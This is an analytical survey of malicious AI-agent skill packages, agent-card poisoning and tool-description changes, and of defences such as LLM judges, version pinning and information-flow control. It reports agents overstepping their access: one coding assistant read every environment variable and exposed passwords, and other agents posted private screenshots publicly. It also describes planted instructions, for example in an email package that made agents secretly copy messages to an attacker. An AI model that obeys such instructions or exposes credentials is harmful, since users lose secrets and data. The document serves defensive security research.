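Many public skill packages are on GitHub, where registries such as SkillsMP and skills.rest find them and list them without vetting them. For *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026), Liu, Chen and colleagues collected 98,380 packages from these two registries in January 2026 and looked for malicious ones.

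The team first searched every package's scripts and instructions for 14 patterns associated with attacks, such as code that gathers access keys. They also used a language model to find hostile instructions that a fixed pattern would miss. They then ran each of the resulting 4,287 suspicious packages several times in an isolated container with fake credentials and recorded what it did. In 762 cases they saw a warning sign, such as a fake key leaving the container or a connection that the package's documentation did not mention.

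Two researchers then independently read the code and logs of all 762. They classed a package as malicious only if both thought it was at least probably malicious. They confirmed 157 as malicious, or 0.16% of the packages they had collected. Most of the others were legitimate tools, such as password managers and security-testing programs, which do some of the same things as malware.

One publisher produced 85 of the 157 malicious packages. Each imitates a different brand, but all 85 follow a common template and share 26 identical lines. Without that publisher, the malicious share would be 0.07%.

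Some of the 157 packages stole data, and others tried to take control of the agent or the computer. Fifty-eight contained code or instructions both to gather credentials and to send data to an outside server. The instructions in one email package made the agent secretly copy every message to an attacker. The team labelled 632 uses of attack techniques across the packages and found 84% of them in the written instructions, not in scripts.

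Chen and colleagues, whose survey appeared in April, looked for both accidental and intentional credential leaks. They started with 170,226 packages that SkillsMP had indexed by 12 February 2026, including some that were no longer active. Running them all would have taken too long, so they randomly sampled one in ten. They found 520 leaking packages in the sample, which suggests about 5,200 in SkillsMP as a whole.

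A search for credential-related words and code reduced the sample to 3,156 candidate packages. The team ran these with decoy credentials and marked a package as suspicious if it leaked in at least two of three ordinary runs or at least one of three runs with planted hostile instructions. Three researchers then reviewed the 1,427 suspicious packages and classified 437 as negligent and 83 as malicious.

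| | Liu, Chen and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Two registries, January 2026 | SkillsMP, 12 February 2026 |
| Packages examined | 98,380, all that they collected | 17,022, a random tenth |
| Run in a container | 4,287 (4.4%) | 3,156 (18.5%) |
| Time limit | 60 seconds | 120 seconds |
| Reviewed by hand | 762 | 1,427 |
| Malicious | 157 (0.16%) | 83 (0.49%) |
| Negligent | Excluded | 437 (2.6%) |

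The two surveys are not independent. All seven people who wrote the first also worked on the second, which has ten authors, and 136 of the 157 malicious packages in the first came from SkillsMP. Both surveys used similar containers and review rules, so a mistake in the method could affect both results.

After the researchers reported their findings, the registries removed all 157 malicious packages from the first survey, and SkillsMP removed all 83 from the second. Liu, Chen and colleagues treat the removals as outside confirmation. The removals support the findings somewhat, but a registry has little reason to keep a package that security researchers have called malicious.

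### Why the malicious shares differ

The malicious share in the second survey is three times the share in the first. Sampling error is an unlikely explanation. The second survey found 83 malicious packages in a sample of 17,022, so the true share is likely between about 0.39% and 0.60%, assuming the packages are independent. The extra registry in the first survey doesn't explain the difference either, because Liu, Chen and colleagues found 136 malicious packages among 73,193 on SkillsMP alone, or 0.19%.

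A more likely reason is that Chen's team ran a much larger share of the packages. Neither team ran packages that its first search had cleared, so neither counted malicious packages that the search missed. Chen's team also ran each package for twice as long, which gave malicious behavior more time to appear.

Liu, Chen and colleagues chose to miss some attacks rather than make false accusations. They rechecked a tenth of the 4,130 suspicious packages they had not confirmed as malicious, and judged 1.9% of those rechecked to be real attacks that needed more than one session to work. If that rate holds for all 4,130, there were about 78 more malicious packages, which would raise the malicious share to 0.24%. Another 93% of the rechecked packages contained triggers that had not gone off within 60 seconds. The researchers did not establish how many of these would have done harm, so the figure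 of 157 is a minimum.

SkillsMP's list also more than doubled between the surveys, although the later figure includes inactive packages. In the same weeks, attackers were uploading malicious packages to ClawHub, a marketplace for users of the personal agent OpenClaw. The security company Koi found 341 malicious packages among 2,857 there, or 12%, and by 16 February it had found 824 among more than 10,700. One of Chen and colleagues' examples, a malicious package for cryptocurrency trading, was in a GitHub collection of OpenClaw skills. Copies from ClawHub may therefore have raised the malicious share on SkillsMP, but neither survey team measured this.

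Other surveys have found very different shares of malicious packages. *Technical Report* (2026) lists 76 confirmed malicious payloads from 3,984 packages, or about 1.9%. Unit 42 cites an early estimate by the security company Bitdefender that about 17% of the OpenClaw packages it had analysed were malicious. That is roughly a hundred times the share in Liu, Chen and colleagues' survey.

The choice of registry probably explains much of this range. Attackers have good reason to upload to a marketplace where users of one popular agent look for new skills. A registry that collects from all over GitHub includes many ordinary packages that hardly anyone installs, which lowers its malicious share.

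An earlier survey by some of the same researchers flagged 26.1% of 31,132 packages as containing a weakness. That figure is not comparable with 0.16% or 0.49% because the survey did not separate mistakes from malice or confirm that the suspicious code ever ran.

Each survey counts a package once, regardless of how many users it has, so these shares are not the chance that a user will install something malicious.

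### Leaks caused by careless developers

Chen and colleagues attributed the leaks in 437 packages, 84% of those that leaked, to negligence. These packages contained 1,371 separate problems, and in 1,007 of them (73.5%) a credential appeared in logs or other output. In their summary, the researchers give this percentage as a share of all vulnerabilities, by which they mean the negligent ones. Output accounts for 59% of all 1,708 problems in the survey, including the malicious ones.

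Some leaks come from an ordinary mistake in which a developer prints a value to check that a login works, then forgets to remove that line before publishing the script. The agent's host adds the script's output to the model's context. One package for Google Workspace, Google's office software, printed the user's access token and a refresh token, which can be used to obtain new access tokens, and both became part of the conversation.

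Of the 520 packages, 394 exposed credentials through their output. The team found that 68 packages, or 0.4% of the sample, sent credentials to a server controlled by an attacker. A randomly chosen package was therefore much more likely to leave a user's secret in a conversation than to steal it.

Chen and colleagues describe 466 of the 520 packages as leaking during normal execution. This probably overstates how often an ordinary user would see a leak. The 520 include the 237 that leaked at most once in ordinary use. The team counted these as negligent because they leaked in response to planted instructions. Such a leak depends on how readily the model follows those instructions as well as on the package. The team ran every package with Claude Code, and a more resistant model might have leaked less.

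In 107 of the negligent packages, some of which also leaked through output, the developer had written a credential directly into the published files. The credential usually belongs to the developer, not the user, and anyone who opens the file can read it without running an agent. About 72% of these cases had signs of AI-assisted development, such as a mention of Copilot, Claude or ChatGPT in the project's change notes. Chen and colleagues suggest that AI coding assistants are spreading insecure habits, but they do not give the share of AI-assisted work among packages without such credentials. If that share is also around 72%, the assistants may have made no difference.

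To limit leaks through output, the researchers recommend that hosts remove recognisable credentials before the text reaches the model. Other designs give the model no access to credentials.

### Why copies outlast a fix

After Chen and colleagues reported their findings, developers fixed 91.6% of the cases in which a credential was written into the files, but the same credentials remained in more than 50 forks. A fork is an independent copy of a repository that anyone can make under their own GitHub account, and it does not change when the original developer deletes a password. Each fork's owner would have to delete the password too, and may not know it is there.

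Even the original repository may still contain a credential after it has been deleted, because GitHub repositories keep their earlier versions. The reliable remedy is to cancel the credential and issue a new one, which makes every copy useless.

Coding agents create further copies of secrets in the files they save. InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026) describes research by the security company Apiiro, published in November. Claude Code saves a user's standing approvals in a local settings file, which can end up containing secrets. Apiiro found 1,122 secrets in such files in public repositories, and another 1,160 in repository histories, shared settings files and saved transcripts of conversations with agents. A secret that appears in a conversation can therefore become public months later if a developer uploads the transcript with the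 rest of a project.

Malicious packages also spread by copying, and cancelling a credential doesn't stop them. Chen and colleagues traced one piece of malicious code to 330 files in 70 repositories, under 15 package names. After someone reported the trading package that contained it, the maintainers banned its publisher and searched for other copies by name. They found four forks, but the code kept spreading elsewhere.

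### The packages with 1.7 million installs

Registries usually count only downloads or installations of a malicious package, so their figures can be far higher than the number of thefts. A download copies the package's files, and an installation puts them where an agent can load them. For a theft to occur, the agent must then run the malicious part, and the data must reach the attacker.

The most widely reported case is in *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* (August 2026), by Zenity Labs, the research arm of a security company. Zenity Labs found a family of malicious packages on skills.sh, a registry run by the cloud company Vercel. The packages imitated those of an AI tool called Paperclip. By 2 August, the registry's counters showed more than 1.7 million installs for the family.

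Press reports presented this number differently. The Next Web's *Malicious AI ‘skills’ turned agents into credential thieves, at scale* stated that it counted downloads, not victims. The headline of TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* paired victims with "1.7 million downloads", although the article explained that these were installs, not unique users.

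The 1.7 million installs could represent far fewer people. Vercel counts installs, so one person who installs a package on three machines adds three. Zenity Labs also added up the counts for several packages that shared a repository and referred to one another, so many users may have installed them together. Individual packages showed close to 300,000 installs each, so about six of them would account for the total. Automated systems that reinstall their tools could have added more installs.

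Some of those installs were also harmless at the time. The registry first recorded installs on 5 July, when the packages were still exact copies of the genuine ones. The attacker added malicious instructions on 11 July. Someone who installed a package before then and never updated it would have kept a clean copy. Invariant Labs had warned in 2025 that tool descriptions could change in this way after approval.

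Even the later versions stole nothing when first installed. The attacker had put the instructions in a set-up guide that the agent was supposed to open only when it needed to install or start Paperclip itself. A user who already had the genuine program running might never have triggered the instructions.

An agent that followed the guide would download a program that searched the computer for secrets and sent them to the attacker's server. Across its versions, the program looked in more than 100 places for SSH keys, cloud logins, database passwords and similar data. Zenity Labs ran the packages in a test environment and saw the program arrive and collect credentials, which shows that the attack worked and the attacker's server was active. Zenity Labs does not know how many real users lost data.

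It advises companies to treat both the machine and the agent as compromised if the program ran. If someone only installed or used a package, companies should investigate, and replace any credentials the agent could reach unless they can rule out that the program ran. Network logs can help because they may show requests to the attacker's server. The agent's record of tool calls might include the command that started the program, but not the stolen keys, which the program sent over its own connection.

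Vercel and Microsoft, which owns GitHub, removed the packages and repositories within 12 hours of hearing from Zenity Labs. By then the malicious versions had been available for about three weeks and had appeared among the registry's trending packages. The same attacker had put two malicious packages on PyPI, the main public library of Python code, where other researchers spotted one in under two hours and the other within an hour. The difference suggests that monitoring was less developed for skill registries than for older code libraries, although two packages are a small basis for comparison. Copies remained on users' machines and in other repositories after the removal from the registry.

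### AIR's planted test

In June 2026, the security company AIR published a skill package to see how far it would spread. According to The Hacker News (2026), the package passed every security scanner AIR tried. AIR advertised it to marketers, salespeople and designers. When an agent ran it, the package sent the user's email address to AIR and did nothing else. AIR reported reaching about 26,000 agents, some of them on corporate accounts.

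This number is much smaller than 1.7 million, but it is closer to a measure of harm. AIR counted the agents by the addresses it received, and it received an address only if an agent had carried out the package's instructions. If the count is right, AIR collected real personal data from thousands of people, although it chose data of limited sensitivity.

The count comes from AIR alone. The Hacker News warned that nobody had independently confirmed it and that AIR was about to launch a marketplace for vetted skills, which AIR promoted in the same write-up. *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* (Constantin, 2026) gave the same figure and linked to The Hacker News, so it adds no independent evidence.

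AIR also stated that it could have taken full control of every agent it reached, but this too is unconfirmed. A hostile version of the package could have done only what each agent's permissions allowed, and those presumably varied between a designer's laptop and a locked-down corporate account.

### Agents that exposed data without an attacker

*'I leaked secrets'* (Udinmwen, 22 November 2026) reports a leak that began with a routine code review. A coding assistant could not find its configuration file, so it read all the environment variables on the machine and exposed working passwords. The leak required no misleading description, because the assistant had permission to read the variables and reading all of them was a quick way to look for a missing setting.

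The article, on the technology site TechRadar, is a secondary account. Its tags include the network security company NordLayer and its product AI Scout, so the report may have originated with a company that sells a remedy. The headline describes the agent as confessing to the leak, but a model's explanation of its own behaviour can be wrong. A log of the commands it ran and their output would be better evidence. Passwords exposed this way should be replaced, but their exposure alone does not show that an outsider obtained them.

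Agents have also put private material on the public internet. Glow, a company that sells security for AI on employees' computers, published *PixelLeak* in September 2026. It describes developers who asked coding agents to summarise their changes, attach screenshots and submit the work for review. Many agents posted the screenshots where anyone could see them. Glow found more than 13,000 internal images from over 300 organisations on GitHub, including pictures of unreleased products.

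The evidence of exposure is stronger here than in the Paperclip case, because Glow could see the images instead of estimating from installs. But a public image may have had no viewers besides the researchers. The number of images also does not measure how serious the leak was, since a screenshot might show anything from a button in a new colour to customer records.

| Case | What was counted | Did agents run it or act? | What reached someone else |
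|---|---|---|---|
| Zenity Labs, Paperclip imitations | More than 1.7 million installs | In Zenity Labs' tests; number of real cases unknown | Number of thefts unknown |
| AIR, test package | About 26,000 agents, by AIR's own count | Yes, according to AIR | Email addresses, sent to AIR |
| Udinmwen, missing configuration file | One reported incident | Yes | Exposure of passwords reported, which is not proof of theft |
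| InfoQ, on Apiiro's research | 2,282 secrets in public repositories | Yes, for secrets that Claude Code saved | Secrets that anyone could read; use by attackers unknown |
| Glow, screenshots | More than 13,000 images | Yes | Images that anyone could view; number of viewers unknown |

These counts don't measure how many credentials thieves went on to use. Such thefts are hard to detect because a copied key still works for its owner, who may notice nothing until someone runs up a bill or enters an account. By then there may be no record connecting the key to a skill package that an agent loaded weeks earlier.

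## Checking agent cards, skills and tools before use

Each of these thefts began with a package that someone could have checked first. A host, registry or employer can check an agent card, skill package or tool definition before the agent shares any data. Researchers have measured how many harmful ones these checks catch and how many harmless ones they wrongly flag.

### Three layers of checks

SecCard, a system that Guirao Aguilera and colleagues published in November 2026, examines an agent card before the orchestrator's model reads it.

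Its first layer compares the card with A2A's schema and discards any file that lacks one of the eight required fields. This removes error pages and other files that are not agent cards, as well as cards with honest mistakes, which seem to be common. Lane (2026), in *Most Published Agent Cards Are Not Actually A2A*, looked for cards on 22,341 web hosts listed in APIs.io, a catalogue of programming interfaces. Sixty-five providers served a card, and only 10 cards passed every structural check. Cards from well-known companies such as Cloudflare were among the failures. Lane's count may be too strict, because it treats as an error a field that Guirao Aguilera and colleagues list as required in the current version. A malicious provider can easily pass this layer by publishing a well-formed card.

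The second layer uses fixed rules to check for commands aimed at a model, unsupported performance claims, mentions of credentials or money transfers, suspicious web addresses, unusual characters, very long descriptions, and skills that don't fit the agent's stated purpose. Each sign adds to a score, and the total classifies the card as benign, suspicious or malicious. Because this layer doesn't use a language model, instructions in the card cannot override the result. But the rules cannot verify whether performance claims are true.

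The third layer is a separate language model, the judge, which reads the card's text and gives one of the same three verdicts. The judge has no tools, no memory and no access to the orchestrator's conversation, so a card that misleads it may get a wrong verdict but cannot make it act. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues let each organisation decide how to combine the verdicts. The accuracy figures below are for the judges.

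### Agent cards on the public internet

To find real cards, the team sent requests to 36.1 million registered domains and found 310 valid ones. Two people read every card independently. They agreed on 300 and settled the other ten by discussion. They classed 282 cards as benign, 27 as suspicious and one as malicious.

The malicious card advertised a cryptocurrency analysis agent and included an instruction for AI systems to recommend it over its competitors. It did not attempt to steal data. The fixed rules rated the card only suspicious, but the model judges detected the instruction and rated the card malicious.

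The two readers judged only the contents of each card, so a dishonest provider with a modest, sensible card would count as benign. The survey also excludes cards in companies' private registries.

*Agent Card Poisoning*, a 2026 conference paper by Deshmukh, Rajurkar and Mamidwar, showed in a controlled test system that altered cards can redirect an orchestrator to an attacker's address. It also compared ways of detecting such cards. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues cite the paper, which shares its title with Keysight's report. Its tests cannot measure how often anyone tries the attack on real users.

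### How many bad cards the judges caught

One malicious card is too few to test a detector, so SecCard used 60 of the benign real cards to create more. It produced ten altered versions of each, one for each type of manipulation it had identified. The types include open instructions to the orchestrator, exaggerated claims meant to win selection, and false descriptions of skills. The 60 originals served as controls. For a second test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 260 hostile cards from scratch.

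Nine models acted as judges, all with the same prompt. In these two tests, a card the team had labelled malicious counted as caught only if the judge also called it malicious. For a card labelled suspicious, a verdict of suspicious or malicious was enough. The table shows six of the nine judges, with their results on the 310 real cards in the last two columns.

| Judge | Altered cards caught | False alarms, 60 controls | Synthetic cards caught | Suspicious or malicious real cards caught | False alarms, 282 benign real cards |
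|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0% | 1.7% | 92.3% | 89.3% | 5.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 92.3% | 6.7% | 86.5% | 100% | 28.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.0% | 5.0% | 81.5% | 96.4% | 25.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.0% | 15.0% | 81.9% | 100% | 45.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 68.8% | 0% | 70.8% | 82.1% | 0.7% |
| Mistral Nemo | 33.7% | 5.0% | 25.8% | 96.4% | 14.9% |

On the synthetic cards, the share caught varied widely by judge, from 25.8% for Mistral Nemo to 92.3% for GPT-5.5. A judge can also reach a high catch rate by flagging too many cards. Claude Haiku 4.5 flagged all 28 of the suspicious or malicious real cards, but also almost half of the benign ones.

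The two false-alarm columns don't agree well. The team drew the 60 controls at random from the 282 benign cards, so a judge's two rates should be similar. But Claude Opus 4.8's rate was 5.0% on the controls and 25.9% on all 282 cards, a gap too large for chance to explain, and most of the other judges also did much better on the controls. Either the 60 cards happened to be unusually easy or the two tests differed in some other way. The rates for all 282 cards are probably the better guide.

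All nine judges caught more of the synthetic cards with open instructions than of those with exaggerated claims. Claude Opus 4.8 caught 97% of the first kind and 57% of the second. Exaggerated claims are normal in advertising, so they stand out less in an agent card than instructions to a model do.

### Why most alarms could be false

Even an accurate check can be wrong most of the time it raises an alarm if very few cards are malicious. The share of correct alarms is:

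correct alarms ÷ (correct alarms + false alarms)

GPT-5.5 flagged 97% of the altered cards and 1.7% of their controls. If an orchestrator with the same rates checks 310 cards, of which one is malicious, as in the survey, it can expect 1 × 0.97 = 0.97 correct alarms and 309 × 0.017 = 5.25 false ones. About 16% of its alarms (0.97 ÷ 6.22) would be correct.

The 1.7% rate is based on one false alarm among 60 control cards, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 9%. GPT-5.5's false alarm rate on all the benign cards was 5.0%, and at that rate only about 6% of alarms would be correct.

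In the actual survey, GPT-5.5 flagged 39 of the 310 cards and was right about 25 of them, or 64%. That share is much higher than 16% because flagging any of the 27 suspicious cards also counts as correct. If only the malicious card counts, at most one of the 39 flags was correct.

A person could read 39 flagged cards in an afternoon. The false alarms are a bigger problem for an orchestrator that finds agents by itself, because it would have to reject 5% of honest providers or wait for someone to review them.

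Open attacks may be even rarer among MCP servers. In *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) searched the code of 14,353 servers from the public MCP registry for hidden instructions in tool descriptions and found none. Kraishan calculates that at most 0.027% of servers have such instructions. But the search recovered tool descriptions from only 4,238 code repositories, which suggests a limit closer to 0.09%, and it could have missed disguised instructions. Even if 0.09% of servers were malicious, only about 5% of alarms would be correct for a check with GPT-5.5's 97.0% detection rate and 1.7% false-alarm rate.

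### Finding malicious skills from a model's attention

Skill packages are harder to check than agent cards because they consist of instructions, so a detector that flagged every command would flag every package. Having a capable model read each package in full avoids this problem but takes more compute as registries grow.

Etteib, Lunghi and Bissyandé (2026), in *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention*, use a model that needs little compute to choose which parts of a skill a more compute-intensive model should read. Language models give some words more weight than others as they process text, and these weights are called attention. The researchers reasoned that a model must attend to a hidden instruction before it will follow it.

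The system first splits a package's SKILL.md file into headings, paragraphs, list items and code blocks. A small model then reads the whole file, prompted to understand the instructions but not to judge them. The system measures how much of the small model's attention each part received and sends the top five parts to a larger model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. If the larger model rates any part as malicious with enough confidence, the system flags the package.

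In a laboratory test with 21 malicious packages and 120 benign ones, the five parts ranked highest by the small model included the planted instruction in 86% of the malicious packages. The complete system caught 52% of the malicious packages and raised no false alarms. Many misses therefore came from the larger model, which cleared text that the small model had correctly picked out. Sending every part to the larger model caught 48%.

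The team then scanned 134,934 packages from three marketplaces. Using the larger model cost about $34, compared with about $76 for reading every package in full. At a false-alarm rate of 1.7%, a scan of this size would produce almost 2,300 false alarms, so the researchers had set a strict threshold, even though it would miss more attacks.

Two of the researchers reviewed 359 packages that either the attention method or a full reading had flagged:

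| Reviewers' verdict | Packages |
|---|---|
| Malicious | 131 |
| Tools for security testing or attack, not aimed at the user | 80 |
| False alarm | 27 |
| Reviewers still disagreed | 121 |

Etteib and colleagues report that 83% of the alarms were correct, not counting the security tools and the disputed packages. If the disputed packages were included, the share would be between 47%, if all of them were harmless, and 90%, if all were malicious.

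Of the 131 malicious packages, 82 were disguised as ordinary tools. Of these, 35 mainly targeted credentials and four intercepted the user's messages. The attention method found 83% of the 82 disguised packages, and the full reading found 45%. The researchers think pages of harmless documentation distracted the larger model during the full reading. These percentages cover only packages that at least one of the two methods flagged. Nobody reviewed the rest, and the laboratory result suggests the scan missed many malicious packages.

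The team also tried two existing scanners on 65 of the malicious packages. SkillSpector caught 13 and Cisco's Skill Scanner caught 10, compared with 62 for the attention method. The comparison favours the attention method because the packages came from the researchers' own alarms, but the results still show that passing a scan is weak evidence of safety, as AIR's test package had already suggested. The attention method does not examine separate scripts, which is a reason to run packages in a sandbox too, as the survey teams did.

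### When an approved tool changes

A check covers only the version that someone examined. In June 2026, Microsoft's incident response team described a scenario in which a finance department approves a tool for checking suppliers' bank details. The tool's developer keeps its name but later rewrites its description so that the agent also sends a summary of unpaid invoices. The new description takes effect without another review, and an analyst who asks about a supplier sees a normal answer.

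Version pinning is meant to prevent a client from using a changed tool definition without new approval. The client compares hashes of the current and approved definitions, as Invariant Labs recommended, and if they differ, it suspends the tool until someone approves the new version. In *ETDI*, Bhatt, Narajala and Habler (2025) add a signature and a version number to each definition, so that the client can also tell who issued the change. They point out that a client that recognises a tool only by name has no reason to ask for approval again when the definition changes.

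Most clients seem to identify an approved tool by its name. *SchemaCaps* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) examined whether eight MCP clients, software kits and scanners ask for approval again when an approved tool's schema starts to accept more data. Six did not. For the other two, Claude Desktop and Cursor, the documentation did not settle the question.

Registries offer little help because the public MCP registry does not store tool definitions. Kraishan could therefore compare only the details it does store, such as each server's short description and web address. Of 8,900 servers with more than one published version, 40.6% had changed a description, an address or a similar detail while keeping the same identifiers. In 370 cases (4.2%), the server's address had moved to a different host. Kraishan thinks most of these moves were routine, but neither the registry nor a client can distinguish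 them from a takeover. Kraishan recommends asking users for consent again after such a move.

Changes are less frequent than readers may infer from the 40.6%. In *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, Bharti (2026) followed the same registry for 89 days and found that only 3.3% of servers changed their short description within 30 days. Kraishan counted more kinds of change over a longer period, and only among servers that had published an update. Bharti recommends rechecking a description whenever its hash changes and regularly sweeping the whole registry. Rechecking only the 5% of servers that had changed most often would have caught about a fifth of the known servers whose descriptions changed next. Bharti studied the registry's summaries, not the tool descriptions that an agent's model reads.

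### How often to ask again

Pinning also triggers requests for approval when honest providers update their tools. Ameur and colleagues counted these requests across 604 releases of 39 MCP servers, published between January 2025 and September 2026.

| The client asks again when | Requests | Changes it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Anything in the definition changes | 2,004 | New behaviour behind the same definition |
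| The input schema changes | 1,197 | The same, and rewritten descriptions |
| The schema accepts something new (SchemaCaps) | 645 | The same, and rewritten descriptions |
| Old calls might stop working | 617 | The same, rewritten descriptions, and 412 changes that let tools accept more |

The SchemaCaps rule requires that, for every field:

values the new schema accepts ⊆ values the old schema accepted

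The symbol means that everything on the left must also be on the right. If a weather tool that took any text as its location now takes only names from a list, the new values are a subset of the old ones, and the client does not prompt the user. If the provider adds an optional field for notes, every old call still works, but the client prompts the user because the agent can now send text that the old schema would have rejected. The client also prompts the user if it cannot determine whether the new values are a subset of the old ones.

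Such additions happen in ordinary updates. One update to Desktop Commander, a tool that runs commands on the user's computer, added a field for choosing the program that interprets those commands. Among the 39 servers, the researchers confirmed at least 76 changes that added or widened a field affecting where data goes, what a tool acts on or how it runs.

The figure of 645 requests is too low for catching leaks through misleading descriptions, because SchemaCaps ignores descriptions and would not notice the rewritten text in Microsoft's scenario. Another 807 of the changes affected only a tool's description or title. If the client asked about those too, the total would be at least about 1,450 requests, or an average of 37 per server over 21 months, though some servers would account for far more than others.

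Ameur and colleagues warn that even 645 requests could lead people to approve changes without reading them, though they did not test how users respond. A company can have someone review each change once for all its staff. Microsoft recommends treating an edit to a tool description as seriously as an edit to the agent's own standing instructions. Reviewers could also have a model read each change first, though its false alarms would add to their work.

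In Ameur and colleagues' demonstration, the server's behaviour changed while the definition stayed the same, and none of the rules they tried caught the change, including a pin on the full definition.

### What vetting can remove

Vetting is worthwhile mainly because it is quick and can stop a hostile card before the host sends the provider any data. GPT-5.5 took about 4.5 seconds to judge a card, and a host can reuse the verdict until the card changes. Users also have few other ways to judge risk. Kraishan found almost no relationship between a server's popularity on GitHub and the number of weaknesses in its code.

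Vetting works best against crude attacks, such as explicit commands to a model or a package that is openly described as a password stealer. It is much less effective against a description that gives a plausible reason for requesting data. The four detectors in ContextLeak's tests missed at least 97% of such descriptions, and a valid signature would not have shown whether the descriptions were true.

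A description may also contain nothing false, as with the hotel company's field for the reason for the trip, so a judge has no deception to find. The check happens before the booking, so it cannot take into account what the user has told the agent.

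## Tracking data and blocking forbidden flows

Information-flow control happens after vetting, when software checks the labels on data just before an agent sends it. In principle, a misleading tool description can't affect this check, which considers only the data and the recipient. But the best-known systems trust tool descriptions, so they only partly protect against this threat.

### Labels and two rules

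Dorothy Denning published a mathematical model of this method in 1976. Each piece of data carries a confidentiality label, which lists who may read it, and an integrity label, which shows whether it came from a trusted source. In Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, software labels the data an agent takes in, passes the labels on to whatever the agent makes from it, and checks them before each tool call.

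Anything made from several pieces of data takes the strictest combination of their labels. It counts as trusted only if all its inputs were trusted, and only people who may read every input may read the result:

readers(result) = readers(A) ∩ readers(B)

In Microsoft's example, Alex asks an agent to deal with unanswered emails. One is from Priya and previews the quarterly sales figures. Another is from Marco, who is not yet allowed to know them. Alex and Priya may read Priya's email, and Alex and Marco may read Marco's. Only Alex may read both, so the agent may not send Marco a reply that it wrote after reading both. If Priya had copied Marco into her email, the agent could send the reply. The check prevents a leak here even though nobody has attacked the agent.

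A sink is a point where data leaves the agent's control. The reader rule allows a call to a sink only if every recipient may read every argument:

recipients of the call ⊆ readers(argument), for each argument

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) adds a trust rule that lets an agent take a consequential action, such as making a payment, only if no untrusted data influenced that action. The reader rule limits what an attacker can learn by changing the agent's behaviour, but it does not prevent the change itself.

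### The hotel booking under attack

Suppose that the travel company in the Lisbon example is dishonest. Its skill entry states that a booking requires the guest's passport number, the background to the trip and an access token for the guest's email. The user's host has labelled the data as follows:

| Data | Who may receive it |
|---|---|
| City, dates, number of guests, price limit | The user and the travel company |
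| Passport number | The user, and others only if the user agrees |
| Earlier conversation, including the hospital appointment | The user |
| Access token for email | The email provider |

The orchestrator's model believes the skill entry and drafts three messages during the task.

| Draft message | Decision |
|---|---|
| City, dates, number of guests, price limit | Allowed, because the company may receive all of it |
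| The same details, the passport number and the earlier conversation | Trimmed: the host removes the conversation and asks the user about the passport |
| The access token, after the company asks for more input | Stopped, because nothing is left once the host removes the token |

The false skill entry changed what the model wrote but not what the host released, since the company does not control the labels.

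A strict reader rule would have blocked the second message entirely. Fu and Fu designed ArguShield to trim such calls instead. It splits a call into values and checks whether each came from an appropriate source, whether the task justifies it and whether it suits the receiving tool. It then releases each value, removes it or prompts the user.

Trimming is easiest when each value has its own field. In a free-text message, a sentence that mentions both the dates and the hospital has to be kept or removed whole unless something rewrites it. Removing a value can also break the call if the tool requires that field. *ToolMinimize*, which rewrites arguments to remove unnecessary personal data, had failures on required fields in 4 of 20 map scenarios.

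### Why one secret restricts everything after it

The example relied on the host being able to track where each value came from. That is easy when an ordinary program copies a date from a calendar. But a language model writes its messages after reading its whole context, and the output doesn't show which parts it used. The model might paraphrase a secret or hint at it through its choice of words.

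Costa and colleagues therefore start by cautiously assuming that everything a model writes carries the labels of everything it has read. In the Lisbon example, the model has read the earlier conversation, which only the user may receive, so the host would have to block all three messages, including the harmless one with the city and dates.

The team used AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 everyday tasks in four simulated settings, to measure the effect. In runs without attacks, adding label checks cut the share of tasks that a basic GPT-4o agent completed from 98.8% to 37.5% in banking, from 93.3% to 20% in the chat program Slack and from 75% to 37% in office work. The checks barely affected travel tasks, because the rules let many travel tools run after the agent had read untrusted text, provided that no confidential data leaked.

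The problem, known as label creep, can spread from one agent to the next. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated how labels spread when agents remember what they have handled and nobody can lift a restriction. Each task had 20 tool calls, and they measured lost usefulness as the share of calls that introduced a sensitive label or ran under one.

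With five working agents and four sensitive calls, routing everything through a central orchestrator raised that share by about five percentage points compared with direct links between the agents that needed to communicate. Arranging the agents in a ring raised it by about three points. Spreading the work over more agents reduced the share, but the number of links to monitor could grow with the square of the number of agents. Giving the sensitive tools to a few dedicated agents also reduced the share. The simulation involved no language models, so it does not show how many real tasks would fail. No arrangement prevented label creep, and Gregory and colleagues conclude that agents also need a way to lift labels.

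### Keeping data away from the planning model

The Dual LLM pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023, relies on the fact that a model cannot repeat what it has never read. It divides the agent into a planning model, which reads the user's request and chooses the tools, and a quarantined model, which reads untrusted text but cannot call any tools.

The planning model receives a name for each piece of hidden data instead of the data itself. For example, it can tell a tool to forward an email it has not read. The host inserts the email's contents when it calls the tool and checks their label at the same time.

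For the Lisbon trip, the host could hide the calendar from the planning model and let it query the quarantined model for the free nights. But the quarantined model has read the whole calendar, so its answer inherits the calendar's restrictions. A free-text answer might also contain the hospital appointment or a hostile instruction.

FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, can limit the form of the answer. A yes or no carries at most one bit of information, a choice from a short list carries a little more, and free text has no fixed limit. The operator can therefore set looser rules for a yes or no than for a paragraph. The AgentDojo tests did not use this feature because most tasks did not need it, so they don't show how much it would help.

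Newer systems vary the same idea. *APPA* (2026) has the agent read untrusted data in a separate branch of its work that can return only answers of a fixed form. ELBA, described in *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026), lets the agent keep using tools after it reads untrusted text, because the labels restrict its later calls.

None of this hides what the user typed. The planning model has to read the user's request, and Costa and colleagues treat user messages as trusted and public by default. If the user mentioned the hospital appointment earlier in the conversation, FIDES would not protect it unless someone gave those messages a stricter label, which would bring back label creep. A host could avoid both problems by starting the booking in a new context that contains only the booking request, but the agent could then no longer use what the user said earlier.

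### Release by the user

Some tasks require sharing data that the labels forbid sharing, such as when a hotel requires a passport number. The user can then declassify the number for that hotel. In a Microsoft prototype for Teams, the host can ask the user before sending a message to anyone who is not on the list of permitted readers, and the prompt identifies those people.

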